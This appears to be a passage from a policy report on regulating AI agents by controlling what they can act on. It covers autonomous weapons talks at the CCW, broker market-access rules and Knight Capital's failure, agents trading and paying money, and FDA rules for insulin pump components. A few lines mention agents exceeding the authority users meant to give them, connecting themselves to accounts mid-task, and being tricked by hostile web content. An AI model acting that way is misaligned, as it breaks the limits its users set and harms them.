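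| Software proposes targets and a US officer approves each one in seconds | Probably does not apply | Requires no senior review | Does not apply |

### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The expert group left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Support for a treaty had been growing. Human Rights Watch reported in September that 76 states wanted to start negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the CCW's members. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes those 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

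Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. The majority argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria added that differing national rules and interpretations could undermine international law, and that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disputes.

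Russia told the same meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons with AI. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States favored voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Türkiye had accepted the expert group's text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and opposed using it as the basis for a binding instrument. It also didn't want to be required to share source code or training data. Britain and China were less definite at the preparatory meeting. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support, and China wanted one acceptable to everyone.

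The CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the majority's proposal shrank, though the account is openly sympathetic to a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Later versions mixed binding and non-binding elements.

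At around two on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the second phrase was gone.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not commit to negotiating a binding treaty. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do the work, and states will decide afterwards whether the result should be binding, according to Jurist. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

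The definition was not the main obstacle at the conference. This is only moderately encouraging for anyone who wants to write a combination trigger, because agreeing on a definition is easier when no duties depend on it. Türkiye called the characterization merely descriptive, and the characterization's last sub-paragraph allows states to reopen it. If it enters a binding protocol, governments will have a reason to argue over which of their own weapons it covers.

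### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program analyses drone footage and phone records and sends an officer 200 proposed targets in a morning. The officer approves each one after ten seconds, and a missile is then launched at it. A person has intervened in every attack, so the system probably falls outside the UN characterization. Under Directive 3000.09, the missile would be semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target.

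An earlier UN draft came closer to covering this case. It included weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation", according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition. The December 2025 text omits those words. The September version still arguably covers some of these systems, because the chair said that personnel must "have themselves determined" a specific group of targets. If a model drew up the list and an officer approved it almost unread, it is debatable whether the officer determined anything. But the chair gave this explanation orally, and a government that uses such software would surely answer that approving a list means adopting it.

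Armed forces already use general-purpose models. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites press reports that American forces relied on Claude for their operations in Iran. Claude's tasks included assessing intelligence and planning strikes as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military decision-making software.

Anthropic had meanwhile refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, in effect a private rule on combinations that drew the line in much the same place as the UN text. Claude could help plan a strike, but customers could not use it in a weapon that attacks without a person. The Pentagon wanted contractors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026 it took coercive action against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, according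 to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A developer's contract can limit a combination before any legislature acts, but the limit may not last if the customer is powerful enough.

The main argument for including recommendation software is that an army could otherwise avoid the rule by adding a token approval step. It could add a button to an autonomous weapon and tell an operator to press it whenever a light comes on, with almost no change in how the weapon behaves. Under a capability test, the rule would still cover the weapon if it could fire without the button, but not if the engineers had made the button necessary.

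Autonomy may also be shifting from individual weapons to the larger systems around them. Just Security expects individual weapons to become parts of a larger network, which would make definitions that focus on the weapon itself harder to apply. CSIS would treat the software that connects the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, warns that states may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI, where recommendation software would naturally belong.

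The main argument against including software that informs targeting is that the rule would be too broad. Armies use software to translate intercepted calls, draw maps and decide which reports an analyst should read first. All of this can influence who gets attacked, so the rule would apply to most of what a modern headquarters does. An officer who approves a target also remains responsible under the laws of war, whereas no person decides on the particular target when a drone selects it alone. And a state that objects to the word "negotiate" is unlikely to accept a broader definition.

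A narrower rule could answer much of the first objection. It would apply only when software proposes a particular person or object for attack and a weapon can strike as soon as somebody approves, so it would not cover translation or maps. The rule could set conditions for approval rather than treat the system as autonomous. For example, it could require that the approving officer see the original images as well as the model's summary and have enough time to reject the target. Armies could still avoid the rule by having the software rank every building in a town by likely military use and leaving an officer to work down the list.

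## Duties on those who control access to markets and payments

Most people who want to trade on a stock exchange have to go through a broker, who can reject an order whether a person or a program wrote it. A *gatekeeper* is a party that controls access to an actuator in this way. Banks and card issuers are gatekeepers for payments, and remote laboratories can be gatekeepers for experiments. An army, however, can own both the software that picks a target and the missile that hits it, in which case no outside gatekeeper can refuse the launch.

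A law can place duties on whoever controls access to an actuator, such as a market or payment system, and regulate only the connection to it. Such a law doesn't have to define a model, measure autonomy or decide whether a fine-tuned copy is a new system. American securities law has long worked this way.

### The Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private market that matches buyers with sellers). It also applies when a broker lets a customer send orders under the code that identifies the broker to the exchange.

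Suppose a small fund's trading program sends its broker an order for 5,000 shares. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker needs controls "reasonably designed" to do four things before the order reaches the exchange:

- reject it if it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject it if the price or size is implausible, or if it looks like a duplicate
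- block it if it breaks a legal requirement that applies before entry, or if the customer may not trade those shares
- keep out any person or account that the broker hasn't approved

If the trade goes through, the broker's surveillance staff must get a report immediately.

The rule doesn't mention algorithms, and the same checks apply if a person typed the order. Each broker chooses its own "appropriate" limits, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention fixes thresholds by weight for everyone. A broker knows its customers' finances better than the SEC does, so it can set limits that fit them more closely. But brokers often make more money when customers trade more, which gives them a reason to set the limits too high, and inspectors have no legal limit to compare a broker's limit with.

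The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so neither the fund nor the company that sold it the trading program can raise the fund's limit. A broker can't assign the financial limits to anyone. The one exception to exclusive control lets it assign particular regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the ultimate customer better. The first broker must carry out a due diligence review and sign a written contract with that customer, and it remains responsible for the checks. SEC staff later said that the customer also must not be trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

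Under the Market Access Rule, the broker controls the risk checks on a customer's trades, so the customer can't turn them off. This is probably the best part of the rule to copy for AI agents. People who use coding agents routinely turn off the approval step because they can change the setting themselves.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. It had been subject to the rule for just over a year when its order router failed on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

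Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused Power Peg's on-off flag. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

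When the market opened on August 1, the flag switched on the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors also got the wrong prices.

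Several controls could have stopped this, but each was missing or had no connection to the router:

- No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit.
- The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when volume was high.
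- Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails referred to the error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight's router was ordinary software, so no rule on AI models would have covered it. A limit on Knight's total exposure that the router could not exceed would have stopped the orders, even though nobody at the firm was thinking about Power Peg. A control at the point of access can work against faults nobody has foreseen, which is valuable when the software is an AI agent whose mistakes are hard to predict.

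Knight was the gatekeeper, and the rule relied on it to check itself. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by using leftover test data, Knight fixed only that particular error. The chief executive was supposed to certify each year that the controls complied with the rule, but instead certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice the difference.

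Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013), less than 3% of the $460 million it had already lost. The risk of a fine that size was unlikely to make Knight careful when the risk of the much larger loss had not. Inspecting gatekeepers before they fail would probably help more than fining them afterwards.

### The European rules on algorithmic trading

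The EU also regulates those who control market access, but it defines the kind of trading it is worried about as well. Under MiFID II, its main law on investment services, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that the definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, confirm them, or process them without setting any parameter.

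The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats a trade as algorithmic if a program chooses the price and quantity, even when a person approves it. For example, the definition covers a trade in which a program proposes buying 10,000 shares at €20.15 and a trader clicks to approve. The trade would fall outside the definition only if the trader decided every parameter, though a program could still have pointed out that the shares looked cheap. ESMA describes the briefing as nonbinding, and its reading gives little effect to the definition's words about human intervention.

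This definition is stricter than one that exempts combinations with real approval. It removes the incentive to add a token approval step, but it covers a great deal. ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. The same test for payments would cover a clerk who checks and pays invoices that a program has filled in.

The EU makes up for some of this breadth by varying the duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) excuses a program from the testing requirements if it only makes investment decisions and people carry out the orders by hand. For programs that execute orders, the firm must:

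- test them in an environment separate from the live one
- have a person designated by senior management authorize their deployment
- set limits beforehand on the number of instruments and venues, the positions, and the price, value and number of orders
- check once a year that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months

The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. To cancel selectively, it has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. A kill function can't reverse trades that have already happened. Knight's orders were turning into trades at 1,500 a second, so cancelling the remaining orders after ten minutes would still have left the firm with almost a million unwanted trades. A kill function has the same limit for an agent's payments if the money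 leaves at once.

The European rules also suggest how regulators could avoid having to decide when a retrained model becomes a new one. Firms must test again after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, such as retraining a machine learning component or replacing an outside supplier or data feed. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Officials therefore ask whether the system may now behave differently, which is vaguer than asking whether it is the same model but more useful. This approach works for supervised firms because they have to keep records of every change, including who approved it, but a household that connects an agent to its bank keeps no such records.

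Rules requiring controls don't ensure that the controls work. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed how firms check orders before sending them. Most firms had such checks, but their practices varied and weren't always robust.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required controls on orders and the registration of some trading firms. It would also have required firms to keep their source code and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena.

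Trading firms consider their code among their most valuable secrets, and they objected that a government agency could leak it or lose it to hackers. Critics also thought officials should need a subpoena to see the code. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require either a subpoena or a vote of its commissioners, but this didn't satisfy the opponents. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had voted against the revised version, became head of the agency in 2017, and the proposal stalled. The CFTC withdrew it in 2020. By then, its majority preferred broad principles to detailed requirements that technology might make obsolete, and it adopted three principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading.

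Access to the code may not have been worth this dispute. An inspector who read Knight's new software might have found little wrong with it, because the immediate fault was that a technician hadn't installed it on one server. Source code would reveal even less about an AI agent, whose behaviour depends largely on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. The Market Access Rule avoids this problem because a broker can check the size of an order without knowing how the customer's software produced it.

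### Agents with accounts and cards

Customers can now give AI agents direct access to markets and payments. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts the user connects. Coinbase has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from customers' accounts since June, within limits the customers set, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

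The American broker Robinhood (2026) opened its accounts and credit cards to customers' agents in May. For trading, the customer puts money into a separate account, and the agent can't reach anything outside it. At first, the agent could trade only shares. For shopping, the agent gets its own virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer can change, and the customer chooses whether to approve each purchase. The customer can disconnect the agent or delete the card at any time.

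These permissions are sensible and resemble the controls that the Market Access Rule requires. The main difference is that the customer sets the card limit and decides whether to approve purchases. Robinhood also states that it doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders.

The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* raises the question of whether such trades satisfy the Market Access Rule and a separate rule on supervision. The Market Access Rule seems easier, because whichever broker puts the agent's order on an exchange has to run the checks. No contract with the customer can change that, since the rule lets a broker assign checks only to another registered broker. Supervision is harder, because a broker that says it doesn't monitor agents can hardly claim to supervise their trading.

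The Market Access Rule protects the broker and the market from orders that are too large or plainly wrong, but even full compliance would do little for the customer. An AI agent could lose a customer's $5,000 deposit through a month of small, foolish trades and still pass every check.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, says that its rules are technologically neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that AI agents may exceed the authority that a user meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict agents' actions and where to involve a person. These suggestions concern agents that a firm uses itself more than agents that its customers use.

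In June, seven House Democrats sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agentic trading. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether the SEC requires safeguards such as funding limits, limits on order size and transaction logs. They also asked whether using an outside agent relieves a broker of any duty, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They requested answers by July 31, but elmerdata.ai's *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) had found no public reply by August 13. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) raises the related question of whether an autonomous system that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice and so falls under the law on advisers.

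Card networks have started to build limits into payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in 2025, issues tokens that let an agent start payments only within defined boundaries, and Visa has worked with the expense management company Ramp on a protocol for trusted agents, according to The Next Web. American Banker's *Robinhood's bet on agentic trading and purchasing is 'wake-up call'* reports that Robinhood's virtual card runs on Visa's network and that a bank issues it. At least two companies besides Robinhood could therefore refuse a purchase. But companies offer these limits as product features, and could loosen them if customers complained.

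Payment law already regulates authorization, though its drafters had human payers in mind. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires a bank to authenticate the payer of an online payment with a code tied to the amount and payee. This is close to the condition that a person's approval should count only if they see the details from a source other than the model. An agent can't easily pay unattended under this rule unless an exemption applies, as one can for payments up to €30 and for payees the customer has marked as trusted.

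American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50. That cap may not apply when an AI agent buys the wrong thing, because the customer gave it the card. A court may find that the agent had at least apparent authority, and the customer would then owe the full amount.

### Who answers for a thousand chairs

Suppose a small company asks its agent to order 10 office chairs and the agent orders 1,000. The model may have misread the request, or the shop's connector may have turned "10.00" into "1000". The company had set a $200,000 spending limit because it sometimes buys machinery, and the bank paid because the order was under the limit. The model's developer, the shop, the company and the bank could each have prevented the mistake, and each can plausibly blame another.

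| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the model behaves in tests and in its own products | Some kinds of error, for all customers at once |
| Toolmaker | Requests that pass through its connector | Badly formed requests, or those without a confirmation |
| Deployer, here the company | The task, the instructions and the account | The connection itself |
| Gatekeeper, here the bank | The amount and the payee, but not the reason | Any payment over a limit |

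Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that disclosure duties don't adequately deal with such fragmented responsibility, which they call the many-hands problem. A duty on a gatekeeper such as a bank depends less on disclosure, because the bank can hold an unusually large payment for confirmation even if the model provider has told it nothing.

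Under EU trading rules, firms can use contracts to divide the work of testing and monitoring, but not to pass on responsibility for compliance. An investment firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the rules, and ESMA expects it to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must ensure that those clients comply too. If the client isn't a regulated investment firm, the access provider alone bears that responsibility.

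Robinhood's terms, by contrast, put the risk on the customer, who is usually the party least able to judge the software. Those terms cover losses, while the European duty covers compliance with trading rules, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the European approach does give an inspector one firm to question.

If a legislature made gatekeepers pay for every bad purchase, banks might refuse agents altogether, and customers would have less reason to set sensible limits. It seems fairer to match liability to what each party can stop. The bank would pay if it let through a payment over the limit, the toolmaker if its connector changed the number, and the company if it had set a careless limit. This leaves the model maker with little direct liability for purchases, although it is the only party that can correct an error for everyone. Foster and Sherman note that AI firms have so far operated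 largely outside securities regulation.

A model maker can also add controls to the agent's interface. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found some with a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites such as a bank's. They suggest that regulators could require such features, but caution that users told to watch may still not pay attention. Such a feature also protects only people who use that company's agent, whereas a bank's limit applies to anything that logs in.

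### Where nobody controls the gate

Each gatekeeper sees only its own customers. If a company's agent has accounts at twelve banks, each bank can enforce its own limit, but none checks the total. The Market Access Rule requires a broker to add up a customer's orders, but only those that go through that broker. Foster and Sherman raise a related worry about agents trained on similar data. Thousands of them might sell the same shares in the same minute, with every order well within its customer's limit. An exchange could see this and pause trading, but no single broker would have a reason to reject any particular order.

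Self-held cryptocurrency is a harder case because it has no gatekeeper. The owner holds a private key, a secret number that software uses to sign payments. The computers that run the network check that the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient, but not who or what signed. An agent that has the key can send the entire balance to a stranger in one payment, and no bank can hold or reverse the payment.

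An AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), which adds that users are responsible in such cases. A broker's check for implausible order sizes is meant to catch this kind of error. The owner of a self-held wallet can add a similar check, but nobody else can require one.

Regulators can try to make another business the gatekeeper, as they have before. Electronic trading systems spread in the late 1990s without fitting the existing categories, and the SEC let them operate under the rules for brokers instead of the rules for full exchanges, as Atkins (2026) recounts in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. SEC staff have now issued a statement on when providers of interfaces that prepare transactions in crypto securities must register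 as brokers. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms, has asked the SEC to settle the open questions through formal rulemaking.

In an earlier letter, SIFMA (2026) placed the boundary at the point where a software company begins to trade or handle orders for other people. This test is reasonable because a company that handles orders can also refuse them. But a developer who only publishes wallet software has no orders to refuse, and users could remove any limit by changing the code. The remaining candidates for these duties are the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. They can question a customer who wants to withdraw $250,000, but they never see an agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it with suppliers who accept it.

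## Approving components that will be combined later: automated insulin pumps

A person with type 1 diabetes can wear a glucose sensor from one company and an insulin pump from another, while a program calculates every five minutes how much insulin the pump should deliver. Nobody approves each dose, so the system is much like the combinations an AI rule would cover, although its program may be a fixed formula instead of a trained model. Too much insulin can make the wearer lose consciousness, and too little can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes acidic.

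The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to review such systems whole. Until 2019 it either cleared an insulin pump as a stand-alone device of moderate risk (class II) or approved it as part of one predefined system in the highest-risk class (class III), as the FDA explained when it changed course. In June 2018, for instance, it approved Tandem's t:slim X2 pump together with Dexcom's G5 sensor. Between March 2018 and December 2019, the agency created a separate class for each part:

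- the sensor, or integrated continuous glucose monitor (21 CFR 862.1355), starting with the Dexcom G6 on March 27, 2018
- the actuator, or alternate controller enabled pump (880.5730), starting with the t:slim X2 on February 14, 2019
- the dosing program, or interoperable automated glycemic controller (862.1356), starting with Tandem's Control-IQ on December 13, 2019

The first device in each class went through a review for new kinds of device. Later ones can use a faster route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the "special controls" for its class. Because these controls require each part to work safely with other parts that may not exist yet, the FDA can regulate a combination without approving it as a unit.

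### From a reading to a dose

The G6's sensor sits under the skin, where an enzyme reacts with glucose and produces a small electric current. A transmitter converts the current into a glucose level and sends it by Bluetooth every five minutes, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA device records.

Control-IQ runs on the pump itself. It predicts the wearer's glucose level 30 minutes ahead from the new reading, earlier readings, the insulin already delivered, and whatever the wearer has entered about food, exercise and sleep. Its target range in normal use is 112.5 to 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the predicted level is too low, it reduces or stops the steady background flow of insulin. If the predicted level is too high, it increases the flow and can add a correction dose. The pump carries out the command, confirms it and records it, and the cycle starts again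 with the next reading. The wearer still has to tell the pump to deliver insulin for meals.

### What each part has to do

| Requirement | Sensor | Controller | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fixed numerical thresholds | Clinical data from the intended users | Maker's own specification, tested across the range of doses |
| Communication | Secure, timely readings | Authenticated pairing; safe response to out-of-range data | Authenticated pairing; safe response to out-of-range data |
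| Dose limits | Not applicable | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum, but the label states the smallest and largest doses |
| Logging | No event log required | Commands, confirmations, faults, alarms, lost connections | The same, plus every delivery |
| Failed link | No gaps long enough to stop connected devices doing their job | Therapy stays safe | Therapy stays safe, for example at a preset rate |

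The sensor has the most exact standard. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires more than 87% of readings to be within 20% of the laboratory blood test value. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must pass this threshold, so a sensor is unlikely to qualify by chance. In the adult study, the sensor may never read below 70 mg/dL when the true level is above 180, or above 180 when the true level is below 70. These errors could make a controller withhold insulin when glucose is high or deliver it when glucose is low. In two studies of the G6 with 324 people, 89.9% of readings were within 20% of the laboratory value.

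No rule sets a maximum dose, probably because people's needs differ so much. Control-IQ's first version was limited to people who needed at least 10 units of insulin a day and weighed at least 55 pounds, because Tandem had found that it might not be safe below those levels. The version that the FDA (2025) cleared in May 2025 is for people who weigh 20 to 440 pounds and need 5 to 200 units a day.

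The rules require a safe fallback when a link fails but leave the details to the maker. Insulet's Omnipod 5 gives no more than the preprogrammed background dose after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to Innolitics. Stopping insulin entirely would be dangerous because the wearer needs some all the time.

Logs help investigators find out which part caused a wrong dose. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) lists being unable to identify the cause as a separate risk to patients. The controller's maker must also have a plan that sets out whether it or the makers of connected devices will handle complaints, investigate them and report injuries. The four parties to the order for 1,000 office chairs had no such plan.

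The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) also requires the controller to connect only to sensors and pumps in the matching classes, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. The label must list the compatible devices and configurations. Even a sensor cleared under the right regulation may not qualify, because the FDA has a separate product code for sensors that are accurate enough for a person making treatment decisions but aren't intended for automated dosing.

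### The trial of the complete system

The FDA reviewed data showing that the pump delivered insulin accurately and communicated reliably. Testing whether a controller doses people safely requires a sensor and a pump, so Tandem tested Control-IQ on the t:slim X2 pump with the Dexcom G6 sensor. The FDA's decision memorandum, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a six-month trial at seven American sites with 168 people aged 14 and over. Researchers randomly assigned 112 of them to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automated dosing.

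The Control-IQ group's time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, a gain of more than two hours a day. The other group's time in range stayed at 59%. A meta-analysis of seven trials, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found a similar gain of about 12 percentage points.

Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The Control-IQ group had 13 reportable episodes of high blood sugar or ketosis (a build-up of acids called ketones), compared with 2 in the smaller group. But home meters recorded raised ketones about equally often, 14 and 15 times, so the FDA thought the difference might be in what people reported. The trial was too small to measure rare harms, and the agency ordered a follow-up study of at least 1,354 users.

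Graham, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate*, followed 3,157 people for a year. Adults had 9.8 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years, compared with 29.5 in historical data, and 1.5 episodes of ketoacidosis, compared with 9.8. Children's rates were also lower. These comparisons probably overstate the device's benefit somewhat. Several of the researchers work for Tandem, which makes the device, there was no control group, and the study left out 566 people who hadn't uploaded any data from automated dosing within 120 days. The researchers also checked reported events and excluded 1,194 surveys whose events didn't qualify. If nobody checked the historical reports as strictly, the checking explains part of the difference.

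### Faults in the parts and faults in the links

Two software faults forced Tandem to suspend the trial temporarily. One caused Control-IQ to stop background insulin and give correction doses when it shouldn't have. In the other, an incomplete dose request wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 people, one of whom developed ketosis. Tandem fixed both with patches. The FDA's memorandum attributes both to the device's software, so they were faults in a component. The trial's only case of ketoacidosis also came from a component, the infusion set that carries insulin from the pump into the body.

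In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app that communicates with its pump because the app kept crashing and restarting. The extra Bluetooth traffic between them drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down early and stop delivering insulin. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. The battery could drain this way even if the pump and the dosing program were both working properly, and a test of either one alone might well have missed the problem.

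Approving each part separately is therefore not enough. The FDA's scheme still relies on at least one thorough trial of a complete combination, and on people reporting problems afterwards. There is plenty of real-world use to learn from. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Breton and Kovatchev (2021) found that automation was active a median 94.2% of the time among 9,451 users.

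### From 120 approvals to 15

Suppose the market has 5 sensors, 4 controllers and 6 pumps. Approving every complete system would take 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 decisions, while approving each part separately would take 5 + 4 + 6 = 15. A seventh pump would add 20 decisions if regulators approve complete systems and one if they approve parts.

Somebody still has to check that the parts work together. Testing every controller with every sensor and every pump would take (4 × 5) + (4 × 6) = 44 tests. The FDA leaves this checking to the companies but reviews their procedures for sharing interface specifications and for confirming that a partner has implemented them correctly. For Control-IQ, it also reviewed an analysis of hazards from third-party devices that met set criteria but had not yet been named.

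Most of the possible combinations never reach patients. At launch, Control-IQ worked with one pump and one sensor, according to *FDA Authorizes a Second Artificial Pancreas System*, by the diabetes charity JDRF. Tandem's simpler controller, Basal-IQ, is compatible only with Tandem's own pump (Innolitics). The device classes make it legally easier to combine components, but companies still have to agree on contracts and do the engineering.

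### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the FDA cleared Control-IQ+, an updated controller, for adults with type 2 diabetes. It cleared a 15-day version of Dexcom's G7 sensor in April and the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December. The agency had approved Medtronic's 670G as a whole system in 2016, but it cleared a separate Medtronic controller on February 3, 2026 (Innolitics) and the company's MiniMed Flex pump on March 12.

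Adding one new insulin, Lyumjev, to Tandem's system took separate filings for the controller and the pump. The controller's clearance in May 2025 included a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a company make specified changes later without a new filing. Tandem's plan lets it update the insulins on the controller's label once the FDA has cleared a compatible pump, and the label may list only insulins cleared for both parts. A similar plan would appeal to AI developers because they change their models often, but the effects of retraining a model are far harder to specify in advance than a new insulin on a label.

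Some products don't fit the original classes, so the FDA has a further one, 862.1357, for a sensor that contains a steroid and works under the skin for up to six months (Innolitics, *21 CFR 862.1357*). Compatibility can also depend on the patient. Tandem has tested Control-IQ+ in a trial with 91 pregnant women, and during pregnancy it must be used with a sensor that is also suitable for pregnancy (Innolitics, *Control-IQ+ technology*).

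### Which actuators could follow this model

Insulin dosing is a narrow task with a measurable safe range, and the parts exchange a small set of known messages. Few of the things an AI agent might control have these properties.

| Actuator | Narrow task? | Measurable safe range? | Known interfaces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating in an office building | Yes | Yes, temperature | Yes |
| Chlorine pump at a waterworks | Yes | Yes, concentration | Yes |
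| Laboratory robot | Only for a fixed procedure | For volumes and temperatures, but not for the danger of the product | Yes |
| Payment account | Only if the owner restricts it | For amounts, but not for whether the purchase makes sense | Yes through the bank's interface, no through shop websites |
| Armed drone | No | For speed and area, but not for whether a target is lawful | Usually |
| Web browser | No | No | No |
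| Hired people | No | No | No |

A regulator could apply nearly the whole scheme to the waterworks. It could set accuracy standards for the chlorine sensor and require the pump to reject doses outside a set range, log every command, and return to a preset rate if the connection fails. These requirements would give some protection whatever controlled the pump, including a general-purpose model.

These protections don't catch commands that are wrong but plausible. If a patient needs two units of insulin and the controller orders eight, the command may be valid and well within the pump's range. The FDA deals with this by requiring clinical evidence for the controller, which is possible because the controller has one job. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test. A regulator could require a separate trial for each job, but the number of trials would again multiply, since 4 models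 and 50 jobs would need 200 trials.

Inputs are an even harder problem. An insulin controller reads from sensors that have met an accuracy standard, whereas an agent with a browser reads web pages and emails that anyone can write, including people trying to trick it. Restricting the agent to approved sources would be reasonable at a waterworks but would make an office assistant much less useful.

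The requirements for the pump are the most useful part to copy for payment accounts and laboratory robots. An account could accept commands only from software that its owner has deliberately paired with it, and keep a record that both the bank and the toolmaker can inspect. Pairing would stop an agent from connecting itself to that account halfway through a task, but the agent could still open a new account with a seller that accepts anybody. If the link failed, the account could hold all payments, which is usually safe. A drone in the air has no equally simple fallback, because it still has to land safely.

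## How the EU AI Act treats agents built on general-purpose models

The FDA can test an insulin controller because it has a single purpose. The EU's AI Act also classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, but an agent built on a general-purpose model may not have a specific one when it is sold. The Act has separate rules for the model inside the agent, so one product can come under both sets of rules.

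Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model. A software firm builds it into an office assistant by adding a browser, email and access to a customer's files. A hotel chain buys the assistant, and its HR department uses it to rank job applicants and send rejection emails.

### One agent on two tracks

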